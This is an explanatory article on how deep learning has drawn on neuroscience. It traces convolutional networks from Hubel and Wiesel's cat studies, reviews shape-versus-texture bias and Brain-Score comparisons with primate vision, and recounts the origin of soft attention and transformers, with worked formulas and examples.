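# What deep learning has borrowed from brains and minds: attention, causality, meta-learning and agency as learning mechanisms

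## What it means to borrow a learning mechanism from the brain

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units joined by weighted connections. A network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cow". The networks' name and first design came from the study of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations with true and false statements. They wanted to describe the nervous system, but laid the foundation of artificial intelligence by accident, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts.

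Some researchers now want to borrow from the mind as well as from the nerve cell, because people often cope with unfamiliar situations after little experience and neural networks often do not. The usual candidates are attention (selecting part of the available information for further processing), causal structure (knowing which things influence which), learning to learn (getting faster at new tasks through practice on many earlier ones) and agency (taking actions that change what the learner observes and learns from). The machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Anirudh Goyal have drawn up a longer list.

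Whether these four can serve as learning mechanisms in machines is a separate question from whether a machine's similarity to a brain predicts how it will behave on data unlike its training data. A mechanism may help for reasons unrelated to biology, and a network may resemble the brain on some measurement and still fail where people succeed.

### How a network learns

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. Training means adjusting them. The engineer first chooses a loss, a formula whose value is large when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones and zero when they match. With n training examples, each an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, the loss is usually an average of the separate errors:

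L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ error( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here f(x; w) stands for the network's output on input x when its weights are w. Gradient descent then finds, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

new w = old w − η · (slope of L at the old w)

The number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

A network with one weight illustrates this. Suppose its output is w·x and its only training example is x = 2 with desired output 6, so the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.64. A second step takes the weight to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, the correct value. Large networks do the same with billions of weights, usually using a small random batch of examples at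 each step.

In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Brains probably learn differently, and *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, explains why. Backpropagation sends the error back through an exact copy of the weights that carried the signal forward, whereas synapses generally run one way. Each layer also needs an error signal that depends on the output of the entire network. Finally, backpropagation separates training from use, which animals probably do not do.

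Networks can learn without an exact copy of the forward weights. In feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adjust until that random feedback points in a useful direction. The method works surprisingly well on various tasks, but Etter still ranks backpropagation, the central mechanism of deep learning, as the state of the art for training networks. The brain's own learning rule remains unknown, but as far as anyone can tell, it is not backpropagation.

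### Why the data never settle the answer

Gradient descent finds weights that fit the training data. It cannot guarantee that they are the right ones, because many different rules fit equally well. Suppose the training data are three points: input 1 gives 1, input 2 gives 2, input 3 gives 3. The rule y = x fits perfectly. So does

y = x + c · (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, since the added term is zero at all three points. At input 4 the added term equals 6c, so the prediction there is 4 if c is 0, 10 if c is 1, and −2 if c is −1. More data do not remove the difficulty. With a thousand points one multiplies a thousand brackets.

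The loss is zero for all of these rules, so it cannot distinguish them. A learner that gives any answer at input 4 must therefore prefer some rules to others for reasons that don't come from the data. This built-in preference is called an inductive bias. It can come from the layout of the network, a penalty on large weights, or details of training such as the starting values. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small detector at every position in an image, and so favour rules that ignore where an object is.

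Every learner has an inductive bias, so the argument is over which one to build in. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued for looking to the brain. They reasoned that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains few that reach human-level intelligence, so it makes sense to study the one system known to have reached it. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an opinion essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues the opposite, using the digital computer as a precedent. When John von Neumann outlined the modern computer in 1945, the only work he cited was the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. Computer science then developed separately from neuroscience and did very well. The precedent is fair, but it shows only that machines can process information without copying brains.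 It doesn't show whether they can generalise as people do without copying them.

How much the choice of bias matters depends on where the new data come from. Imagine a classifier trained on photographs of farm animals in which nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every other animal stands in a barn. The rules "it has the shape of a cow" and "the background is green" fit these pictures about equally well. New photographs from the same farms test in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Both rules score well on this test, so the score can't show which one the classifier learned. A photograph of a cow on a beach tests out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on data from a different source, and there the background rule fails. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps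 prediction in the training data but stops holding when conditions change.

The beach picture is also a new combination of familiar parts, if the classifier has seen beaches before. Researchers call handling such combinations systematic generalisation. Their standard examples come from language, where a person who knows a verb can immediately use it with a noun they have just learned.

Someone who suspected the grass rule could test it by cutting the cow out of its field and pasting it onto sand. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of only observing its value. Someone who only observed those farms would keep seeing cows and grass together. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, gives the system some of the same power, because its actions partly determine what it sees next.

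### What a borrowing can copy

Calling a method "brain-inspired" doesn't specify what the engineer took from the brain. The usual vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio held that the nervous system needs description at four nearly independent levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the commitment of that algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. Marr later settled on three levels, the version still in use: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical circuit that runs the procedure.

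Addition was his example. The problem is the same for everyone who adds, and a few rules define it, such as the rule that the order of the items doesn't change the total. One procedure for solving it is to add the digits from right to left and carry. An electronic cash register and a child with a pencil may both follow that procedure, though they have no physical parts in common. A second child who counts on her fingers solves the same problem as the cash register, but with a different procedure and different physical parts.

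The level at which a mechanism is borrowed matters a great deal for predicting behaviour on new data. Two systems that solve the same problem agree wherever both get it right, but that is little help in predicting what happens when one of them goes wrong. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Poggio gave up their first algorithm for stereo vision as an account of the brain, mainly because of evidence from human perception. A shared procedure therefore gives some reason to expect shared mistakes, much more than a shared problem does.

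Hassabis and colleagues placed their programme at the levels of problem and procedure. They regarded the physical details as less relevant and used biological plausibility as a guide, with what works as the final criterion. The Blue Brain Project and neuromorphic computing, by contrast, try to imitate the specifics of neural circuits. One result in Etter's survey illustrates what such imitation can bring. Nerve cells mostly either excite their neighbours or inhibit them, a regularity known as Dale's principle, while an artificial unit typically does both. Networks that obey the principle train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals. This is useful to neuroscientists who want a realistic model, but it gives engineers no gain in training efficiency.

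Many borrowings are looser than these. Dropout is a training method that uses only a random subset of a network's units to process each example, which helps the network generalise beyond its training data. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to randomness in how neurons fire, while The Transmitter's essay links it to the failure of synapses to transmit. Either might have inspired its inventors, but since both are plausible sources, dropout is not a close copy of either. We also can't work out from either how much dropout should help, or on what data.

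### How much AI owes neuroscience

In October 2026 The Transmitter ran an exchange on how much AI has borrowed from neuroscience. For his contribution, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra traced citations between the two fields. He found a real link that is gaining momentum but remains narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. In his view, the machinery behind AI's recent achievements draws surprisingly little on neuroscience.

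Two commentaries on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* pages disputed this. One cited the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers as a substantial footprint, and the many design choices in current AI tools that parallel supposed properties of the brain. The rising number is compatible with Duarte's finding, since the link can stay narrow as more papers appear. The parallels are weak evidence of influence, because engineers and evolution may reach the same design separately.

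The other commentary argued that citation graphs may underestimate the influence because people also carry ideas between fields. This seems the stronger objection. When Hassabis, Kumaran and their two co-authors wrote their 2017 paper, all four held posts both at DeepMind and in a university department or institute of neuroscience or psychology. David Sussillo, the subject of The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The ideas such people bring with them may not appear in a reference list. The commentary concedes that its own way of tracing the history is less quantitative, so it is hard to judge how much citation graphs miss.

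In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) advocate AI that draws on neuroscience and expect it to be more efficient and wider in scope. But they describe the two fields as only loosely connected so far.

Borrowing concerns where an idea came from. An idea from a neuroscience laboratory may do nothing for a network, and one from linear algebra may turn out to match the brain. Hassabis and colleagues argued that if neuroscientists find a known algorithm at work in the brain, this strongly supports its place in a general intelligence and would justify more engineering effort even on a version that performs poorly. This is sensible advice on where to spend effort, but it doesn't identify the new data on which the algorithm will succeed.

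### Three tests

Finding that out requires looking at behaviour. Suppose a team adds a component modelled on primate vision, which examines a scene one region at a time, to the cow classifier, and accuracy goes up. The team should first compare its system with a matched baseline, a plainer network of the same size, trained on the same data and tuned just as much. Otherwise the gain may come from the extra weights, or from the weeks the team spent tuning its own design while leaving the baseline at default settings.

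If the gain survives, we still need to find its cause. The new classifier probably differs from the plain one in several ways: it crops the image, works in several steps, and chooses where to look. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. If regions picked at random work as well as chosen ones, then choosing where to look, the part borrowed from the primate, does not explain the gain. Replacing a part is often more informative than deleting it, because a network trained with a component may fail without it even if a much simpler substitute would have worked.

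The remaining test is whether the analogy predicted anything out of distribution. People recognise a cow on a beach, so a classifier that processes pictures as people do should recognise it too, and its errors on odd photographs should resemble human errors. The team can write that prediction down before anyone collects the beach pictures, which matters because results in this field are easy to explain after the fact. Etter, for instance, acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build neuroscience into artificial networks, and suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of biological computation. He may be right in many of those cases. But if successes count in favour of copying the brain and failures count only against the current state of neuroscience, no result could count against the analogy.

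## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Convolutional networks are the oldest well-documented borrowing from the brain. Researchers have also examined this likeness more closely than any other, by comparing the networks with people and with recordings from monkey brains.

### From cat neurons to postal codes

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and getting almost no response to the light and dark spots they projected. After several hours with one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun" (Hubel's phrase, quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research). The cell was responding to the faint line of shadow from the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

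Hubel and Wiesel then sorted such cells into two types. A simple cell responds to an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, and a weighted sum of the light in its patch of the visual field roughly predicts the strength of its response. A complex cell also has a preferred angle, but it tolerates shifts in the edge's position, as *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell collects signals from several earlier cells whose patches lie along a line, so an edge on that line excites them all. In their scheme, a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions, and fires when any of them does.

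Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a network with a similar hierarchy. He stacked layers of feature detectors, which correspond to simple cells, and layers of pooling units, which correspond to complex cells. The network learned without labels. After he had shown it a set of patterns repeatedly, each pattern activated just one unit in the last layer, regardless of its position or small changes in its shape or size. The wiring scheme would lead one to expect this, though he had tested it only on simple patterns in a simulation.

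Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Labs kept the local detectors and trained them with backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used digits from postal codes on American mail and reported a 1% error rate when the network could reject about 9% of the digits as unreadable. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), also from the group, trained a network of about 1,000 units on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this second paper the earliest real-world application he knows of for a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

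LeCun and colleagues justified the design on statistical grounds. They wanted as few adjustable weights as possible without overly reducing what the network could compute, because this makes correct generalisation more likely. That argument does not depend on neural recordings from cats.

### What convolution saves

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. For a 3×3 filter w and an image x, the output at row i and column j is

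y(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), with a and b each running over −1, 0 and 1.

If every row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, the output is zero on a uniform patch and large where the image turns from dark on the left to bright on the right. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, much like a simple cell.

Connecting every pixel of a 32×32 greyscale image to every unit in a next layer of the same size takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Limiting each unit to a 3×3 neighbourhood cuts this to 9,216, ignoring the borders. Using the same nine weights at every position, which engineers call weight sharing, cuts it to 9. Real layers use many of these nine-weight filters, but 64 of them need only 576 weights on this image.

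Reducing the million weights to nine imposes an inductive bias, because the nine can express only rules that treat every location alike. When the image shifts by one pixel, the outputs shift by one pixel too. A pooling step that keeps only the largest output in each neighbourhood then hides most small shifts. Learning also benefits, since an edge anywhere in any training image helps to adjust the same nine weights.

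Local connections and pooling have counterparts in the cortex. Weight sharing, which reduces the 9,216 weights to 9, has no known counterpart, because each cortical cell has its own synapses and nothing copies a change in one cell to its thousand neighbours. Weight sharing is therefore an engineering addition to the local connections, which were inspired by studies of the cat's visual cortex.

### A cat in elephant skin

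By the mid-2010s convolutional networks classified photographs very well, and a common explanation was that they assemble edges into parts and parts into objects, somewhat as people were thought to. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. An animal's outline and its skin normally appear together, so the team separated them with style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. One resulting picture showed a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

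There were 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories. The team built them only from objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly on their own. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral between shape and texture. The score, known as shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither category:

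shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. When an image showed a cat with elephant skin, people usually identified it as a cat, while ResNet-50 usually identified it as an elephant.

The team then retrained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the style of a randomly chosen painting had replaced each picture's texture. Its shape bias rose to 81%. Since the architecture had not changed, convolution alone can't have caused the preference for texture. The training data made it possible, because small patches are often enough to classify an ordinary ImageNet photograph. A variant of ResNet-50 limited to 9×9-pixel patches still put the right label among its top five guesses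 for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the stylised ones.

This affects out-of-distribution generalisation. The ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% on ordinary photographs to 16.4% on stylised ones (again counting the top five guesses), while the network trained on stylised images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs it had never seen. The network trained on stylised images also coped better with almost every kind of distortion except blur. However, its first guess was right for only 60.2% of ordinary photographs, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs closed this gap.

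### Arguments about the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the elephant skin in the images carries bits of outline and colour as well as texture, and that it also covers the background, so the texture category takes up more of the picture. They also argued that people may have been nudged towards shape because the icons they clicked were silhouettes. There is some support for the point about backgrounds. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture outside the object, ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias as stylised training gives on the original images.

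Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Without fine texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% on the shuffled images, so much of the weakness came from training.

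However, shuffling an image may simply do more damage than smoothing it. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds of damage on one scale. Using fixed, hand-designed image features, they calculated the ratio of the distance between categories to the spread within each, and defined damage as the proportion of this ratio that an alteration removes. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. But the study also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, so the reversal can't be attributed to equalizing the damage alone, and the scale is only as good as the hand-designed features.

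Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in the shape-bias ratio in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores the same 80% as one that gets 80% and 20%. On the original images, with every ImageNet label available, the networks they tested named the shape only 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%. The direction of the original finding probably holds for older convolutional networks, but its size is harder to trust.

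### Bigger models and a baby's eyesight

On the original score, later models have closed much or all of the gap with people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported 87% for ViT-22B, which was trained on about 4 billion images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that image generators matched people when used as classifiers, choosing the label that best accounts for a picture. Models that combine vision with language score lower. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most of them gave the shape answer more often than the texture answer, and that rewording the prompt could move one model's score between 49% and 72%.

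In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) achieved a strong shape bias with far less data by borrowing from visual development instead of anatomy. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. The team compiled measurements of how sight develops from birth to age 25 and degraded the training images to match, so a ResNet-50 began with a newborn's view and ended with an adult's. With 1.5 million images, its shape bias reached 90%, against 34% for the same network trained on sharp images. A milder version of the schedule reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the network trained on sharp images.

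| System | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, stylised photographs | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Most vision-language models, answering questions | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87% | *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |
| ResNet-50, infant-like training | 90% | Lu and colleagues |
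| Image generators Parti, Stable Diffusion, Imagen | 92%, 93%, 99% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |

In the infancy study's ablations, the slow growth of contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias to 73%, while blur alone, which earlier work had credited, raised it only to 41%. All three factors together gave 85% in that comparison. Showing the same degradations in random order worked less well than showing them in order of age.

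The team also tested shape recognition with pictures in which the layout of a scene forms a hidden abstract figure. Their network named the figure in 36% of cases, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 12% to 21% for the large chatbot models they tested. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored only 14% despite its high shape bias, so a network can do well on the conflict images without recognising shapes as people do.

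The newest results are mixed. In October 2026, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image encoders still mostly follow texture, and that language guidance during training moves them towards shape. In November, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) extended the comparison to other conflicts between cues, and every vision-language model it covered differed substantially from people on at least one. When an image showed one object and a written word named another, people answered with the object 67.5% of the time. As the Qwen3.5 models grew, their rate rose from 29.4% to 96.5%, from below the human rate to above it.

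### Scoring networks against neurons

Researchers can also test the likeness by comparing a network's internal activity with the brain's. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) is a combined benchmark that rates a network by how well it predicts recordings from the primate visual system and primates' behaviour. The recordings come from the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1, where cells respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to whole objects.

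Suppose a monkey has seen 2,560 images while electrodes recorded from its IT cortex. The scorer shows the same images to the network, takes the activity z(x) of one layer for each image x, and fits a linear formula for every recording site:

predicted response = W · z(x) + b

It fits W and b on 90% of the images, predicts the responses to the remaining 10%, and correlates the predictions with the electrode recordings. It does this ten times and scales the result by the highest score that noisy recordings allow. For behaviour, it compares the network's pattern of confusions between objects with that of the primates.

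A high score means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the IT neurons, in a form that is easy to extract. The network doesn't have to contain anything that resembles an IT neuron, because the fitted weights W can mix thousands of units in whatever proportions work.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) built their objection on this in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Researchers call deep networks the best models of biological vision because the networks classify images most accurately and best predict human errors and brain signals. But most of the images in these tests don't come from experiments that vary one property at a time, so nobody can tell which features produce the good predictions. If a neuron fires for the shape of an elephant and a network responds only to the skin, the network will still predict the neuron very well on ordinary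 photographs, where the shape and skin appear together. The cat in elephant skin would reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues want models that explain the results of experiments designed to test hypotheses, and they argue that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology. The blog Error Statistics, in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), states the general principle that agreement with data supports a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false.

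One reply is to add the missing experiments. Brain-Score aims to adopt many, "ideally all", of the field's experimental benchmarks, and falsification is among its stated purposes. A finding from psychology that networks fail to reproduce would then become another benchmark. This is reasonable, but the platform averages its benchmarks, which can hide an important failure on one of them. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found that, across 80 models and 69 measures, neural and behavioural scores barely correlated (mean 0.198), and behaviour alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the overall score.

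*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a commentary published alongside the article, accepts that networks often match human accuracy with strategies humans don't use, and adds that the problem is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. It recommends different data and learning algorithms rather than giving up on networks. The stylised photographs and the infant-like training both support this, since each changed a network's strategy without changing its architecture. These results also mean that any resemblance to human vision owes less to the architecture inspired by the cat's visual cortex than the usual history suggests.

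### Better classifiers, no better models of the brain

For a while, more successful networks seemed to be more like the cortex, as they should be if that likeness explained their success. But Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, argued that the most accurate networks were by then getting worse at matching IT. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the argument to three benchmarks, on which the match with primate vision levelled off or declined as accuracy rose.

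Comparing networks off the shelf has a weakness, since they differ in size, data and training all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 of their own. With C standing for training computation in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the scores followed two curves:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

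neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

The neural score levels off at 0.48, less than half the maximum. The behavioural score approaches a perfect 1, but its exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap takes about 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computation. Enlarging the dataset helped more than enlarging the network.

The study finds a plateau, not the decline that Linsley and colleagues describe, perhaps because it uses different recordings. In both cases, better classification eventually stops producing a better model of the neurons. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, November 2026) found the same plateau across eight datasets, from electrode recordings in macaques to human brain scans. Training networks on the brain recordings raised the match moderately on most datasets. The largest gain came from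 using more recordings to fit the formula that links network to brain. This raises the score without changing the network, which gives some weight to Bowers and colleagues' worry about what the score measures.

### Taking the convolution out

Vision transformers are the most direct test of the value of the built-in structure, because they discard most of it. They cut an image into square patches and combine them with soft attention, a weighted average explained in a later section. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, so the network must learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to belong together. Some weight sharing remains, since the network processes every patch with the same weights.

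Gokce and Schrimpf trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on amounts of data ranging from one image per category to the full dataset. Two convolutional families, ResNet and EfficientNet, matched the neural recordings fairly well before any training. Vision transformers needed many more images before their scores began to rise, and then largely caught up. CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network modelled on the ventral stream, scored highest when there were few images, but its lead shrank as the data grew. In the 2026 study, vision transformers could overtake it.

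Gokce and Schrimpf did not train all the networks the same way. They used the developers' own training recipes for the vision transformers and for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional family, and a simpler shared recipe for the other networks. ConvNeXt also started slowly, although it is convolutional, so the recipe or other design details may account for part of the early gap. The catching up is easier to interpret. Convolution builds in something that a network can otherwise learn from enough images, so it helps most when training images are scarce.

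Networks without convolution do not seem to be more fragile. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, vision transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks when images were blurred or warped, and their features continued to predict human brain responses better as the images degraded.

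## Attention in translation models, transformers and the brain

Soft attention, which vision transformers use in place of convolution, is a weighted average of stored items in which the weights depend on how well each item matches a query. It comes from machine translation, and one of its inventors named it after human attention. The name fits the original version fairly well, but it fits the version in current language models less well.

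### One vector for every sentence

In 2014 a typical neural translation system consisted of two recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves at each step. The first, the encoder, read the English sentence and reduced it to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The second, the decoder, wrote the French sentence from that vector. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one, and earlier work had shown that translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer.

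Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck. They kept a separate vector for every English word and gave the decoder a new mixture of these vectors for each French word.

Call the vectors h₁, h₂ and so on. Each describes one English word together with its surroundings. Let s be the decoder's state just before it produces the next French word. A small network, a, first gives every English word a score:

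eⱼ = a(s, hⱼ)

The softmax formula then turns the scores into weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Finally, the weights give an average of the vectors:

c = Σⱼ αⱼ · hⱼ

The decoder chooses the next word from c, its own state and the previous word. The training data doesn't mark which English word goes with which French one. All three steps are smooth, so backpropagation can trace a translation error back to the scores and train the small network along with the rest of the system.

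The weights the system learned usually made sense. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight went first to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. To translate "the man", it had to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the choice depends on the word after "the". The weights covered both English words, and the system correctly produced "l'homme".

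The team compared translation models with and without attention on 3,003 English news sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translator | Trained on sentences of up to 30 words | Trained on sentences of up to 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 13.93 | 17.82 |
| With attention | 21.50 | 26.75 |

Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, still scored higher, at 33.30, but the networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences with no unknown words, a network with attention that had trained longer scored 36.15, against 35.63 for Moses, which had trained on an extra 418 million words of text.

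The gain was largest on long sentences, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. Scores dropped sharply with length without attention, but the network with attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat the network without attention trained on up to 50. Long sentences were a mild out-of-distribution test for the 30-word network, and it performed well on them. One test sentence said that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". By that point in the sentence, the translation from the network without attention had drifted from the original meaning, and it said, in French, "based on his state of health".

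Both kinds of translation system trained on the same data for about five days, but the attention system also had a larger encoder because it read the sentence in both directions. Some of the nine-point gap may come from that difference, though a larger encoder alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with sentence length.

### How it got its name

Bahdanau explained the origin of attention in an email that Andrej Karpathy published, and Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism* reprints part of it. He first planned to use two cursors, one moving through each sentence, but this was too complicated for the time he had. He then thought of letting the decoder learn where to put its cursor in the English sentence. The idea came partly from translation exercises he did while learning English in middle school, which involve looking back and forth between the two texts. He called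 the system RNNSearch. Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last revisions of the paper, where it appears only in one passage about the decoder.

Bengio told Turing Post that he knew of earlier networks that attended to parts of an image, and of older work in cognitive science. But he mainly argued from how people translate. He compared translating with a fixed vector to reading a whole book in French and then writing it out in English from memory, whereas a human translator looks back at the page. He explained that attention had to be soft because backpropagation can't gradually adjust an all-or-nothing choice of a single word. The network instead divides a fixed amount of attention across all the words.

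According to Bahdanau, cognitive science papers did not influence the idea of the weighted average. Both accounts suggest that the idea was borrowed from watching people translate, not from laboratory findings about attention. The comparison with a translator still led to the correct expectation that looking back helps most when there is most to remember. The softmax came from the needs of training.

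Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, claims priority for attention. In the early 1990s he described a network that stores associations by changing a second network's weights as it processes a sequence, and in 2021 researchers showed that this method is equivalent to attention without the softmax. Turing Post found no evidence that his work had influenced the 2014 paper.

### Attention without recurrence

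In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model built mainly from soft attention, without recurrence or convolution. Their reasons were practical and did not draw on human attention. A recurrent network has to process a sentence one word after another, whereas attention handles all the words at once on parallel hardware and connects any two of them in a single step.

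The transformer multiplies each word's vector by three sets of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. The query and keys determine how much weight each word receives, and the values carry the content to be averaged. In the 2014 translator the decoder's state had served as the query, and each English word's vector had been both key and value. In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, so every word gets a new vector that depends on the words around it. This can distinguish a river bank from an investment bank. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the formula is

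Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The matrix QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors match. The number d is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose one query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three keys, after division by √d. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 (real ones are vectors), the output is about 14.2, which is closest to the best match's value of 10 but raised by the other two.

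Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, typical scores are eight times as large as with d = 1. Without the division, the scores in the example might be 16, 8 and 0. The first word would then get more than 99.9% of the weight, and small changes in the scores would hardly affect the output, so gradient descent would have almost no slope to follow.

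Averaging also blurs detail, so the transformer runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel with different learned weights. Because a weighted average ignores word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a position encoding to each word's vector. This pattern of numbers identifies the word's place in the sentence.

The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. On English-to-French it scored 41.8, a record for a single model, after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Bahdanau had not foreseen that attention could be the core operation of a network. When he read the transformer paper, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

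### What attention means in psychology

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a typical experiment, a person keeps their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue indicates where a faint striped pattern is about to flash up. The person then reports which way the pattern is tilted. People do better when the cue was right than when it was wrong. The same light reaches the eye in either case, so the difference must come from how the brain processes it. The psychologist Michael Posner made this design famous around 1980.

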